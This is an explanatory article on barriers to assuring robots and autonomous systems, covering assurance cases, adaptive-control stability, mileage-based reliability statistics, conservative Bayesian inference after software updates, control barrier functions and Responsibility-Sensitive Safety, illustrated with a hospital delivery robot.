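# Barriers to assuring robots and autonomous systems: adaptation, limits on behaviour, reuse across domains, explanations and handover

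## The five barriers and where the list comes from

A robotic and autonomous system (RAS) is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world with little or no moment-to-moment human control. Examples include self-driving cars, survey drones, underwater inspection vehicles and the carts that fetch goods in a warehouse. A dishwasher also runs unattended, but it is automatic rather than autonomous. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Foresight review of robotics and autonomous systems* (2016) explains that an automatic machine reads a few precisely placed sensors and steps through a predetermined cycle, whereas an autonomous one has to interpret changing surroundings and choose what to do. This freedom to choose makes autonomous machines useful, but it also makes it hard for engineers to show in advance that the machines will not hurt anybody.

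Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It differs from safety because a machine can be safe even if nobody can demonstrate it, or dangerous despite convincing documentation.

### How an assurance case works

Engineers usually justify their confidence in a system with an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use and setting. The nuclear, aviation and autonomous-vehicle industries use such cases, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how researchers have begun to sketch them for frontier AI systems since 2024. The definition in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) requires the argument to be made "for a defined application in a defined environment", and much of the trouble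 with autonomous machines stems from that requirement.

Goal Structuring Notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. The overall claim goes at the top, for instance that a machine is acceptably safe to operate. Below it the engineer writes a strategy, such as dealing with the hazards one at a time, and then a smaller claim for each hazard. Every branch ends in an item of evidence, such as a test report or a fault tree, which is a diagram of the failures that could combine to cause the hazard. The claims' context (the machine, place and use) and assumptions go beside them. Arguing hazard by hazard works only if the engineers have found all the credible hazards, so the case has to record that as an assumption. In the notation, an assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement", and everything beneath the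 claim depends on it.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group warns that drawing an argument in the notation does not make it true. The international standard ISO/IEC 15026-2 specifies what an assurance case must contain and how its parts connect, but sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. A reviewer still has to judge whether the evidence is strong enough to support the argument.

### What the usual case takes for granted

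Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, writes that current safety engineering practice is restricted to deterministic systems in well-defined operating contexts, usually with a human operator as the last fallback. An aircraft autopilot is one such system. He concludes that current practice does not support certifying machines that learn and act in the open world.

Assurance by testing relies on a fixed design, because the results describe only the version tested. Lloyd's Register Foundation points out that certifiers check a system against a specification, and that a system that learns in operation may learn something that undermines the measures used to verify its safety. One answer is to let the system learn only offline, then switch learning off before testing and keep it off afterwards. The Foundation concedes that this loses some of the benefit of learning.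 It also doesn't address ordinary software updates. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that an autonomous system may change faster than the usual sign-off and review process allows for.

A robot that welds car bodies works in a known environment, behind barriers with interlocks that protect the operators. The arrangement is not completely foolproof, but engineers can test it. On a street or a hospital ward, nobody can list all the critical conditions, and it is very hard to defend the assumption that the engineers have found every credible hazard. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reaches the same view. It explains that simple protective devices are a poor substitute because, to swerve around a person safely, a machine must anticipate that person's speed and direction and allow for whatever its sensors cannot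 see.

The common response is to define an operational design domain (ODD), which states the conditions, such as place, weather and speed, in which engineers designed the machine to work. This reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) describes SACE, which builds an autonomous system's safety case in eight stages, as a method for domains that are complex but known, so somebody must still learn the domain. According to *Assured Autonomy* (2020), an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, so engineers should state how sensitive their conclusions are to a shift in that context.

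The Foundation's review calls it a "myth" that even skilled operators can suddenly take control safely. Its examples of people overwhelmed by information are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic in 2009. According to the review, success depends on how much the person has to absorb, how long they have before the critical decision, how well trained they are and how closely they were paying attention beforehand. This is the judgement of an expert panel, which supports it with accidents rather than controlled experiments, and "myth" is probably too sweeping when there is plenty of time. The surprised operator lacks situation awareness, which is a grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next.

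The Foundation prefers machines that fail well, if necessary by making "a considered or graceful pause". When a system cannot continue, it should reach a stable state, such as a safe stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. A stopped system can be stable but still in great danger, as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway.

### From the 2016 review to the list of 2018

Lloyd's Register Foundation is a charity that owns Lloyd's Register Group, which assures ships, energy plants and other high-risk assets. The Foundation commissioned the review partly to look for "white spaces", problems on which its money could make a difference. Five principal authors, including the roboticist David Lane of Heriot-Watt University, met an international panel of engineers, lawyers, ethicists and officials in London in March 2016, and the Foundation took further comments online. It published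 the review in October. Most of the recommendations concerned the assurance of autonomous systems, because the panel saw the white space there. According to the review, methods for assuring systems that learn "have still to be developed".

A year later, the University of York (2017) announced the £12 million Assuring Autonomy International Programme, led by John McDermid, a specialist in software safety. The Foundation provided £10 million and the university £2 million. The programme began work in January 2018 and officially launched on 5 July, according to the University of York's *AAIP press release* (2018). It ran until 2023, and the University of York's *The Assuring Autonomy International Programme* reports that it funded 26 trial projects. Its successor, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, opened in January 2024. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Centre for Assuring Autonomy* gives 2028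 as the partnership's end date.

In the month of its launch the programme issued a paper on what it called critical barriers to assurance and regulation. The same list is still online as the University of York's *Critical Barriers to Assurance and Regulation (C-BARs)*. A critical barrier, on its definition, is a problem that people must solve for a particular system or domain in order to avoid one or more of five risks:

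- nobody can deploy a safe system, and its benefits go to waste;
- an unsafe system goes into use, for lack of clear evidence about its operation;
- safe technology comes into use slowly;
- a whole domain, such as health care or shipping, makes little progress in adopting it;
- accidents and incidents reach a level that leads to a backlash.

Three of these concern delays to good machines and only two concern harm, which fits a programme whose sponsors wanted the technology in use. A note to the definition adds that the lack of an assessment method does not always keep a machine off the market. Regulators sometimes approve a system because, without an agreed way to assess it, the rules give them no grounds for rejecting it. The same gap in knowledge can therefore block a safe robot in one industry and allow an unsafe one into use in another.

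The paper lists fourteen questions in alphabetical order, from adaptation to verification, so their order does not reflect importance. The questions are based on expert judgement. The paper acknowledges that they may overlap, and some clearly do. For example, the question about monitoring overlaps with the one about handover, because an operator who has stopped paying attention cannot take over. The questions about explanation and accident investigation overlap in much the same way. The list records which problems a group of specialists found hard in 2018. It does not show how often each one has actually delayed an approval or contributed to an injury.

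The first five, in plain words, are these.

1. Adaptation: when a system changes after approval, how can anyone show that it is still safe? York's wording concerns systems that adapt in operation, for example through machine learning, but an update from the manufacturer raises the same difficulty.
2. Bounding behaviour: how can engineers find the limits within which a system is safe, and make sure that it stays inside them or stops safely first?
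3. Cross-domain use: if a capability works well in one setting, what would show that it is good enough for another?
4. Explanation: which of a system's decisions need explaining, to whom, and how, when the machine makes many of them every second?
5. Handover: when a system returns control to a person, how can its designers ensure that the person understands the situation well enough to take over?

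### One robot, five questions

York's example of cross-domain use is a mobile robot that avoids obstacles in a factory and might do the same in a hospital. The example can be extended to cover the other four barriers.

Suppose a mobile robot has carried parts around a factory for two years without injuring anyone. Its assurance case describes dry, level floors, marked lanes and trained adults in work boots, and the evidence consists of braking tests, detection tests and the factory's own logs. A hospital now wants the robot to carry linen and medicines. That context would not hold in the hospital, where the corridors contain children, drip stands, walking frames and people who are unsteady on their feet. In Goal Structuring Notation, a context applies to the entire argument beneath the claim, so the engineers have to recheck every branch, including those that seem unaffected. The battery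 tests are probably still valid. The two years without injury may be very weak evidence that the robot is safe in the hospital, because the factory had no children or people using walking frames.

The supplier responds by retraining the obstacle detector on pictures of hospital corridors and sends the robot new software. The robot now recognises walking frames, but it may no longer recognise everything it used to. The hospital cannot use the earlier detection tests to check this, because they were run on the old software. If the robot also keeps learning on the ward, there is no fixed version to test.

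Then a cleaner mops the floor. The distance the robot needs to stop is

*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*μg*)

where *v* is its speed, *t* the delay before the brakes act, *μ* the friction between wheels and floor, and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres a second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and a friction of 0.6 on the dry floor, the robot stops in about 0.49 metres. If water cuts the friction to 0.2, it needs about 0.87 metres. (The values are illustrative.) A scanner that triggers the brakes when someone comes within 0.6 metres is enough on the dry floor and 27 centimetres short on the wet one. The remedy looks simple: below about 1.2 metres a second the robot can again stop in time. But something has to detect the water before the braking distance matters. That is a job for a run-time monitor, a separate function that watches a system in operation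 and can trigger a safe response, and a monitor that works by sensing wheel slip will notice the problem only once the wheels are slipping.

One afternoon the robot brakes hard, centimetres from a patient on crutches, and logs "obstacle detected". That entry is true and would satisfy most people, but the robot might have braked late because its detector lost the patient for half a second against a bright window. An explanation is faithful if it gives the actual cause of the decision, not just a plausible one. The ward manager, the supplier's engineer and an investigator would each want a different amount of detail. Somebody also had to decide, long before the incident, which of the robot's many decisions per second to record.

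Finally, the robot finds a bed blocking a junction, stops and calls a porter, who is busy two corridors away. Takeover time is the time from the request until the person acts on the controls. Here it includes finding the robot and working out why it stopped and what is coming round the corner. Unlike a car at speed, the robot can usually wait, but not for long if it is blocking a resuscitation team's path.

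The five problems also contribute to one another. A lower speed limit on wet floors could cause more blocked junctions and so more calls to porters. If the porters complain, the supplier may send an update that makes the robot more likely to squeeze past, and the hospital then faces the adaptation problem again.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

The hospital could use several kinds of evidence, each with different strengths. The stopping-distance formula holds for every case that meets its assumptions, a guarantee that no finite set of tests can provide, but it doesn't show how slippery the corridor gets. Performance tests can measure how often the detector misses a walking frame, but only in the lighting and with the frames that the testers chose. For the porter, the hospital would want experiments with people, which can separate the effect of a better alert from that of more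 practice, though volunteers who expect an alarm are not quite like staff in the ninth hour of a shift.

Records of machines in service show how often the machines cause harm in real settings. However, the machines must run for a long time before the records are informative about rare injuries, and a rate seldom reveals its cause. An accident investigation can trace in detail how a design failure, a missed signal and an inattentive person combined on one day, but it does not show how many similar days ended without harm. Trial projects show whether engineers can put together a case for a real machine and whether a regulator would find it persuasive. Laws and standards set out what a supplier must demonstrate and to whom, and they can require evidence before anyone knows how to produce it.

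## Theory and calculation: a system that changes after approval

Engineers use the word "adaptation" for retraining the hospital robot's detector, for any learning on the ward, and for adjustments that a machine makes many times a second.

### Three timescales of change

A self-tuning controller continuously adjusts a few numbers, called parameters, for example to keep a drone level after it picks up a load. Its structure stays fixed, and engineers can write down the rule for changing the parameters. A model that learns in service changes over hours or weeks, using data it gathers itself, and may have millions of parameters. A fleet that receives updates changes in steps, each time the manufacturer retrains or edits the software and sends the new version to many machines.

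Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that a robot's memory can store records or skills for later use while its parameters stay the same. Switching off training before a test therefore doesn't fully freeze the robot's behaviour, because its memory may go on changing. When training does produce new parameters, they say engineers must validate them before release.

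Mathematical proof helps most with the self-tuning controller, and statistics help most with the updated fleet. A system that learns in service is harder to assure because it has too many parameters for the classical proofs and no version lasts long enough to build up a record. An assessor can treat the learning as a rapid series of updates, but the fleet calculations then apply under their least favourable conditions.

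### Why a self-tuning controller can be stable

Take the simplest case, a machine described by one number *x*, say its tilt. The tilt changes at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *u*

where *u* is the controller's command and *a* is a constant that the engineers do not know. If *a* is positive, the machine tips further and further when left alone. The controller applies *u* = *r* − *kx*. Here *r* is the instruction from outside, and *k*, the gain, sets how hard the controller pushes back against the tilt.

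The engineers also choose a reference model, an ideal response *z* that obeys d*z*/d*t* = −*mz* + *r*, with *m* positive. The error is *e* = *x* − *z*, and the controller retunes its gain by the rule

d*k*/d*t* = *γxe*

where *γ* sets the speed of tuning. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, study a controller of this form.

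With the gain at *K* = *a* + *m*, the machine would behave exactly like the model. Nobody knows *K*, but the proof does not need its value. Subtracting the model's equation from the machine's gives

d*e*/d*t* = −*me* − (*k* − *K*)*x*

Now put the error in the tilt and the error in the gain into one quantity, *V* = *e*²/2 + (*k* − *K*)²/(2*γ*). When *V* is differentiated, the first part contributes −(*k* − *K*)*xe* and the second contributes +(*k* − *K*)*xe*. These cancel, which leaves

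d*V*/d*t* = −*me*²

The right-hand side is never positive, so *V* can never rise and neither error can grow without limit, whatever the value of *a*. A further step shows that *e* tends to zero. The gain is not guaranteed to settle at *K* unless the instructions vary enough to reveal the machine's behaviour. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proofs of this kind for much broader classes of machine.

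### Rohrs's counterexample

The proof covers every value of *a*, but it assumes that the first equation is complete. A real machine has effects that the equation omits, such as a delay in the motor's response and flexing in the frame. Control engineers call these unmodelled dynamics. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) pointed out that all the stability proofs relied on the restrictive assumption that the designer knows the machine's relative degree. This is roughly the number of stages of lag between command and response. Every physical machine has extra lags at high frequencies, so in practice nobody knows its relative degree exactly.

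They then showed how the tuning rule can turn this omission into a failure. The rule multiplies two signals and adds up the product over time. If both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency and in step, the product is

*A* sin *ωt* × *B* sin *ωt* = *AB*/2 − (*AB*/2) cos 2*ωt*

The cosine averages to zero, but the constant *AB*/2 accumulates, so the gain climbs steadily until it excites the unmodelled lags. The correction then arrives half a cycle late, and the controller pushes the machine in the direction it is already moving. This process can start with an instruction that contains a sine wave at certain frequencies, or with a persistent disturbance at any frequency, including mains hum or a constant sensor offset.

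The failure can be slow to appear. In an example with illustrative values, *a* = 1 and the command passes through a lag with a natural frequency of 15 radians per second and a damping ratio of 1. Under Hussain and colleagues' stability conditions, a fixed gain then works only between 1 and about 26, whereas any gain above 1 would work without the lag. The instruction is zero, and the tilt sensor has a constant offset of 0.5. The controller cannot bring the reading quite to zero, because holding a tilted machine still takes a steady push. The reading now serves as both *x* and *e* in the tuning rule, so the gain rises at a rate proportional to the reading squared and never falls. With *γ* = 1, the gain passes 26 after about six hours, so a one-hour test would miss the problem.

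The runaway gain is proved mathematically, but the step from there to instability is partly heuristic, and Rohrs and colleagues supported it with simulations. In their 1983 report, they concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be used with confidence in practical designs. In the journal version (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985), they limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published. They also accepted that varied instructions, mostly at low frequencies, can keep the loop stable, though perhaps only when modelling errors are extremely small. Aviation engineers had their own reason for concern, because an X-15 rocket plane with an adaptive controller had crashed in 1967.

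One repair is to cap the gain. Hussain and colleagues prove that with a suitable cap every signal in the loop stays bounded, for a defined class of unmodelled dynamics that includes Rohrs's example. In the tilting machine the cap would have to lie above the largest plausible *K* and below 26. The engineers therefore need an upper limit on *a* and enough knowledge of the lag to calculate the 26. Assuming that the model's error is within a known bound is far more reasonable than assuming that the model is complete, but somebody still has to establish that bound for the actual machine.

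Recent theory also gives conditional guarantees. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a much wider class of machines, as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. When a neural network serves as the model, a larger network may leave less unmodelled, but it can also lower the threshold. How these two effects balance is still an open question.

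### How many miles a claim needs

For a neural network that recognises pedestrians, nobody can write an equation as simple as the one for the tilting machine, and assessors fall back on counting failures. Suppose a vehicle has a fixed chance *λ* of causing a death in any mile, independently of every other mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *λ*)ⁿ, which for small *λ* is very nearly e^(−*λn*). To claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *λ*, an assessor wants a run so long that a vehicle as bad as *λ* would complete it without a death with a chance of only 1 − *C*. Setting e^(−*λn*) = 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

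*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *λ*

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so *λ* = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With *C* = 95%, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, and *n* is 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. Waymo's cars had driven just over 20 million miles by 2020, and have driven many more since.

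By this formula, showing that a car is ten times as safe as a human driver takes ten times the distance needed to show that it is equally safe, and a single death during the test makes it longer. The distances are manageable for less dangerous machines. For example, a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles needs about 3,000 miles without a failure.

The 95% means that a vehicle with a fatality rate equal to the bound would have had only a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the vehicle is safe, which also depends on what the assessor believed before the test. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this probability is also almost exactly 95% if the assessor starts by treating every probability of a fatal failure per mile, from 0 to 1, as equally likely, though hardly anybody believes that about a car.

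### What an update does to the evidence

All 275 million miles describe one version of the software. Suppose the test has left the assessor 95% sure that this version meets the bound, now as a degree of belief, and the manufacturer sends out an update. From simulation and regression tests, which rerun old cases on the new software, the assessor is 90% sure that the new version is no worse than the old one. The new version certainly meets the bound if both beliefs are true. In the worst case the 5% of doubt and the 10% of doubt do not overlap at all, so the guaranteed belief is

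0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

If the two beliefs were independent, the figure would be 0.855, so the pessimistic assumption lowers it only slightly here. A more careful manufacturer, whose updates are each 99% sure to be no worse than the one before, would still reach 0.85 after ten updates, because each subtracts 0.01. A year of weekly updates at 99% leaves 0.43 guaranteed, or 0.56 if all the beliefs are independent. To keep the guarantee at 0.90 for the year, the assessor would need to be about 99.9% sure of every update.

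These figures are lower limits, and the fleet may well be much safer than they suggest. An update can be slightly worse than its predecessor and still meet the bound, and new miles without a death restore confidence. But the assessor cannot claim more than these limits without further evidence.

A manufacturer might justify a belief of 0.99 by pointing to its record of good updates. By the same formula, it would need about 300 updates in a row, none of them worse than the last, to show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in a hundred is worse. This assumes that somebody could tell whether an update was worse. For deaths nobody could, because each version would first have to drive hundreds of millions of miles. Zhao and colleagues also point out that a falling failure rate does not show that every update helped, and that a forecast based on the trend will miss a bad update until the next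 failure.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao, Peter Bishop and other researchers have developed a fuller treatment, conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely have grounds for choosing one, and when a test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on what they assumed. In the conservative method, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. Of all the prior distributions that fit those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

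Suppose the assessor believes with probability *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than *ε*, the developers' target. After *n* miles without a death, the guaranteed belief that the rate is below a less demanding bound *p* is

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The formula assigns the remaining doubt, 1 − *θ*, to a rate just above *p*, which is the hardest to rule out by testing. Zhao and colleagues take the human death rate as *p* and a rate a hundred times lower as *ε*. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence, compared with 275 million in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. An assessor who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Prior evidence, such as verification of a simple backup system that can stop the car, can therefore replace a great deal of test driving.

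For an update, the assessor also believes, with probability *φ*, that the new version is no worse than the old one. The least favourable prior then has three parts: with weight *θ* + *φ* − 1 both versions meet the target, with weight 1 − *θ* both are just worse than the bound, and with weight 1 − *φ* the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is bad. The first weight has the same form as the simple sum above. Driving the old version reduces the second weight but not the third, because a nearly perfect old version would pass any test.

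The table assumes *θ* = 0.90 and 69 million death-free miles on the old version. Zhao and colleagues report the mileages for 1, 0.99 and 0.80; the other figures follow from their formula.

| Prior belief that the update is no worse | Guaranteed belief in the bound just after the update | Further death-free miles needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | none |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | about 19 million |
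| 0.90 | 0.84 | about 117 million |
| 0.80 | 0.74 | about 170 million |

If confidence that the new version is at least as good as the old one drops from 1 to 0.99, the driving required rises by 19 million miles. At 0.90, no amount of driving on the old version could raise the guaranteed belief in the new one above 0.89. A very long clean record can even count against the update, because the better the old version looks, the more likely the new one is to fall short of it. Zhao and colleagues call this effect "too good to be true".

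At 0.80 or 0.90, the update needs more miles than the original car did, so an assessor might reasonably ask why they should not start afresh. They could if they had the same 90% prior confidence in the new version that they once had in the old, but the calculation gives them only a comparison between the two. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* is even more pessimistic about machine-learning components. It says data from previous versions is probably unusable for a reliability claim, because nobody can explain the models well enough.

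Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the method to an easier problem, in which the software stays the same and the season changes from winter to summer. In their numerical example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones, and additional winter data adds less and less. They leave software updates to future work.

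The method is conservative only in its choice of prior. It still assumes that failures in successive miles are independent and equally likely, that conditions of use stay the same, that *θ* and *φ* are justified, and that failures have been recorded properly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether a car should brake. If the log records that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger, the assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to use the log cautiously. Sorting failures into these two types is hard, because a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that the braking was necessary.

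### Safety cases that change with the system

If every update weakens the evidence, an assurance case that is never revised soon stops matching the system. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which engineers maintain throughout a system's life. The engineers identify what they are unsure of, analyse data from operation, and revise their confidence in the claims that the data affect.

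*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. The robot slows above one dose rate and halts above a higher one. Before deployment, engineers check a mathematical model of this behaviour, and a software tool turns some of the results into an argument in Goal Structuring Notation. In operation, monitors check the assumptions behind each claim and keep a confidence score for it. A claim reopens if its score falls below a set level, such as 0.95. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and use estimates of cost and safety importance to decide which evidence to renew first.

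Only the first phase exists so far; the monitoring and the handling of updates have been designed but not built. The tool regenerates parts of the argument when the model or its results change, which removes some clerical work and the errors it causes. The model check has the same limit as the stability proof, because it covers every behaviour of the model but the robot may do something the model leaves out.

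Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, built the step that changes the confidence score and tried it on a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and the rest is uncertainty. Before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%, which gives a belief of 0.956 and almost no uncertainty. They then added some uncertainty by hand to allow for doubts about the test data.

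In operation, a monitor examines ten camera frames at a time and counts a violation for each frame in which the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. If these results were simply added to the 2,440 earlier observations, five violations in ten frames would lower a belief of 0.956 only to 0.954. Herd and Heinemann therefore merge the new evidence with the old and then move part of the belief directly to disbelief, in proportion to the violations, so that confidence falls at once and recovers slowly.

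In a driving simulator, the method behaved as intended. Belief in the detector dropped when it missed several cones, probably because some hid others, and then slowly recovered. Belief rose on a stretch without violations, and much uncertainty remained after a short drive at night. Herd and Heinemann's curves, which cover a handful of scenarios, show that the score moves in the right direction. They do not show that a score of 0.9 deserves more trust than one of 0.8, or that acting on the score would prevent accidents. The penalty makes the score responsive, but it also means the score can't be interpreted as the probability that ordinary Bayesian counting would give.

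### Whether the warning comes before the harm

When a safety case is updated with operating data, a fault may come to light only when somebody gets hurt, depending on what the monitors count. Suppose an update makes a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers, at 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles. The fleet would drive 9 million miles on average before the first death, and a monitor that counts deaths could not detect the problem until then. In standards, such a measure is known as a lagging indicator.

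A leading indicator counts events that precede harm and are more common than the harm itself. If the same fault raised hard braking from once in 10,000 miles to once in 1,000, 10,000 miles would produce about ten events instead of one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The expected number of deaths over that distance is about 0.001. The objection therefore largely fails for faults of this kind.

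It is much stronger when the fault suppresses the signal that would reveal it. A car whose detector no longer recognises some pedestrians will not brake hard for them, so hard braking might become rarer as the car becomes more dangerous. The monitor in Herd and Heinemann's test could count missed cones only because the simulator knew where every cone was. A car on the road doesn't have that information, so it would need a second, independent sensor or a person to review the video, and a review takes time.

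A staged release limits the harm a faulty update can do before a review finds the fault. Suppose the review takes a week and each car drives 100 miles a day. If 1,000 cars have the update, they cover 700,000 miles in that week, with 0.08 expected deaths. Ten cars would cover 7,000 miles, with fewer than 0.001 expected deaths. But ten cars need ten days to collect the 10,000 miles that 1,000 cars collect in a few hours. Salako and Muhammad describe a method by Bishop and colleagues, "confidence bootstrapping", that ties each stage of a release to a conservative forecast of how long the fleet will run without a failure. Operation is limited while confidence is low and expands as safe miles accumulate.

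A weekly review is far too slow for a self-tuning controller, which can go from steady to unstable in seconds. Even so, such a controller may have a leading indicator. The tilting machine's gain climbed for six hours before anything went wrong. A monitor could have stopped the tuning at a gain of 20 if the engineers had known about the lag and worked out that the danger began at 26.

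## Theory and calculation: keeping behaviour within known limits

A monitor that stops the tuning at a gain of 20 protects the tilting machine only because engineers have already worked out that the danger begins at 26. Generally, during design, engineers find the limits within which a machine is safe. In operation, something has to detect that the machine is close to a limit, early enough for the machine to reach a safe state before crossing it.

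### Speed limits from stopping distances

Suppose the hospital robot carries a tall load of linen and has to brake gently to keep it upright. It can see 2.5 metres ahead, reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes at *b* = 1 metre per second squared. With *b* in place of *μg*, the earlier stopping-distance formula becomes

*d* = 0.3*v* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 1.5 metres a second, it travels 0.45 metres before the brakes act and 1.125 metres while braking, or 1.58 metres in all. If a wet floor halves the deceleration to 0.5 metres per second squared, it needs 2.70 metres, which is 20 centimetres further than it can see. Setting *d* to 2.5 metres and solving for *v* gives the highest safe speed, about 1.96 metres a second on the dry floor and 1.44 on the wet one.

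The robot can easily measure its own speed, but it also has to determine which limit applies. Suppose it is travelling at a permitted 1.9 metres a second on a dry floor and reaches a wet patch just as a patient steps out 2.5 metres ahead. It now needs 4.18 metres to stop. The robot therefore has to set its limit for the floor ahead rather than the floor beneath it. Slowing from 1.9 metres a second to the wet-floor limit of 1.44 while still on the dry part takes about 1.34 metres, including reaction time, so the robot has to detect the water from at least that far away.

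### Control barrier functions

The speed limit is one case of a more general idea. Let *D* be the distance to the nearest stationary obstacle ahead, and define

*h* = *D* − 0.3*v* − *v*²/(2*b*)

This is the distance the robot would have left if it braked now. The safe set consists of all combinations of *D* and *v* for which *h* is zero or more. It excludes some states in which the robot hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer avoid doing so, such as moving at 1.5 metres a second towards a wall one metre away. When no obstacle is in view, engineers should set *D* to 2.5 metres, because somebody may be standing just out of sight.

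*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to find *h* for other machines. Engineers choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as full braking, and calculate the smallest clearance during that manoeuvre for each possible starting state. For a robot braking towards a wall, the clearance is smallest when it stops, which gives the formula above. For a machine with many joints, engineers may have to simulate the manoeuvre, and the calculation becomes difficult as the number of variables grows.

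Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays inside such a set exactly when *h* is never falling at the boundary, where *h* = 0. A controller could satisfy this condition by ignoring the boundary until it got there. A control barrier function spreads the condition over the whole set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

In the simplest version, *α* is a positive constant. If *α* is 1 per second, a robot with one metre to spare may let that distance shrink by no more than one metre per second. With ten centimetres to spare, the limit is ten centimetres per second, and at the boundary the distance may not shrink at all. The function *h* is a control barrier function if, in every state, at least one available command satisfies the condition.

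A machine that starts in the safe set is guaranteed to stay there if its controller always meets the condition and gives commands that don't change too abruptly with the state. This is because *h* never drops below *h*(0)e^(−*αt*), which shrinks exponentially from the starting value but never reaches zero.

For the robot, *D* shrinks at the rate *v*, and braking at a rate *c* reduces *v* at the rate *c*. Putting these into the condition and solving for *c* gives the least braking allowed:

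*c* ≥ (*v* − *αh*) / (0.3 + *v*/*b*)

On the dry floor, at 1.5 metres a second and with *α* = 1, the robot need not brake until its spare distance drops to 1.5 metres. At the same speed, it must brake at 0.56 metres per second squared with half a metre to spare, and at 0.83 with nothing to spare. The brakes can supply 1, so the condition can always be met. On the wet floor they supply only 0.5. If the software still uses the dry value of *b*, it may require 0.83, which is more than the brakes can deliver, and the guarantee no longer holds. With the correct value of *b*, the required braking at this speed never exceeds 0.45. The theorem also assumes that commands take effect at once. The term 0.3*v* allows for the delay, and engineers have to check separately that it is large enough.

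Engineers usually apply the condition through a safety filter, which changes each command as little as possible. If the navigation software commands enough braking, the filter passes the command on; if not, it substitutes the least braking that meets the condition. The navigation software can therefore be an unverified neural network.

Ames and colleagues point out that such a controller also steers the machine back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out, but a robot with negative spare distance may hit the wall before it gets back. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a larger version of the set. Engineers can compensate by making the original set smaller if they know how large the disturbances can be. As with the self-tuning controller, the gap between the model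 and the machine needs a proven bound.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a road the obstacle is often another moving vehicle, which may brake without warning. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules for driving safely around such vehicles, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and wanted an alternative to proving safety by driving many miles, which has to start again after any change to the planning software. A car can check any plan against a proven rule, whichever version of the software produced it.

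For two cars in one lane, let *v* be the rear car's speed and *w* the front car's. The rear car reacts in time *ρ*, accelerates at up to *a* while reacting, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at no more than *B*. The safe distance is

*d* = *vρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*)

or zero if this comes out negative. The first three terms give the rear car's stopping distance in the worst case, and the last gives the front car's shortest. With a stationary obstacle and no acceleration, the formula reduces to the hospital robot's. For two cars at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with *ρ* = 0.5, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8, it gives about 40 metres.

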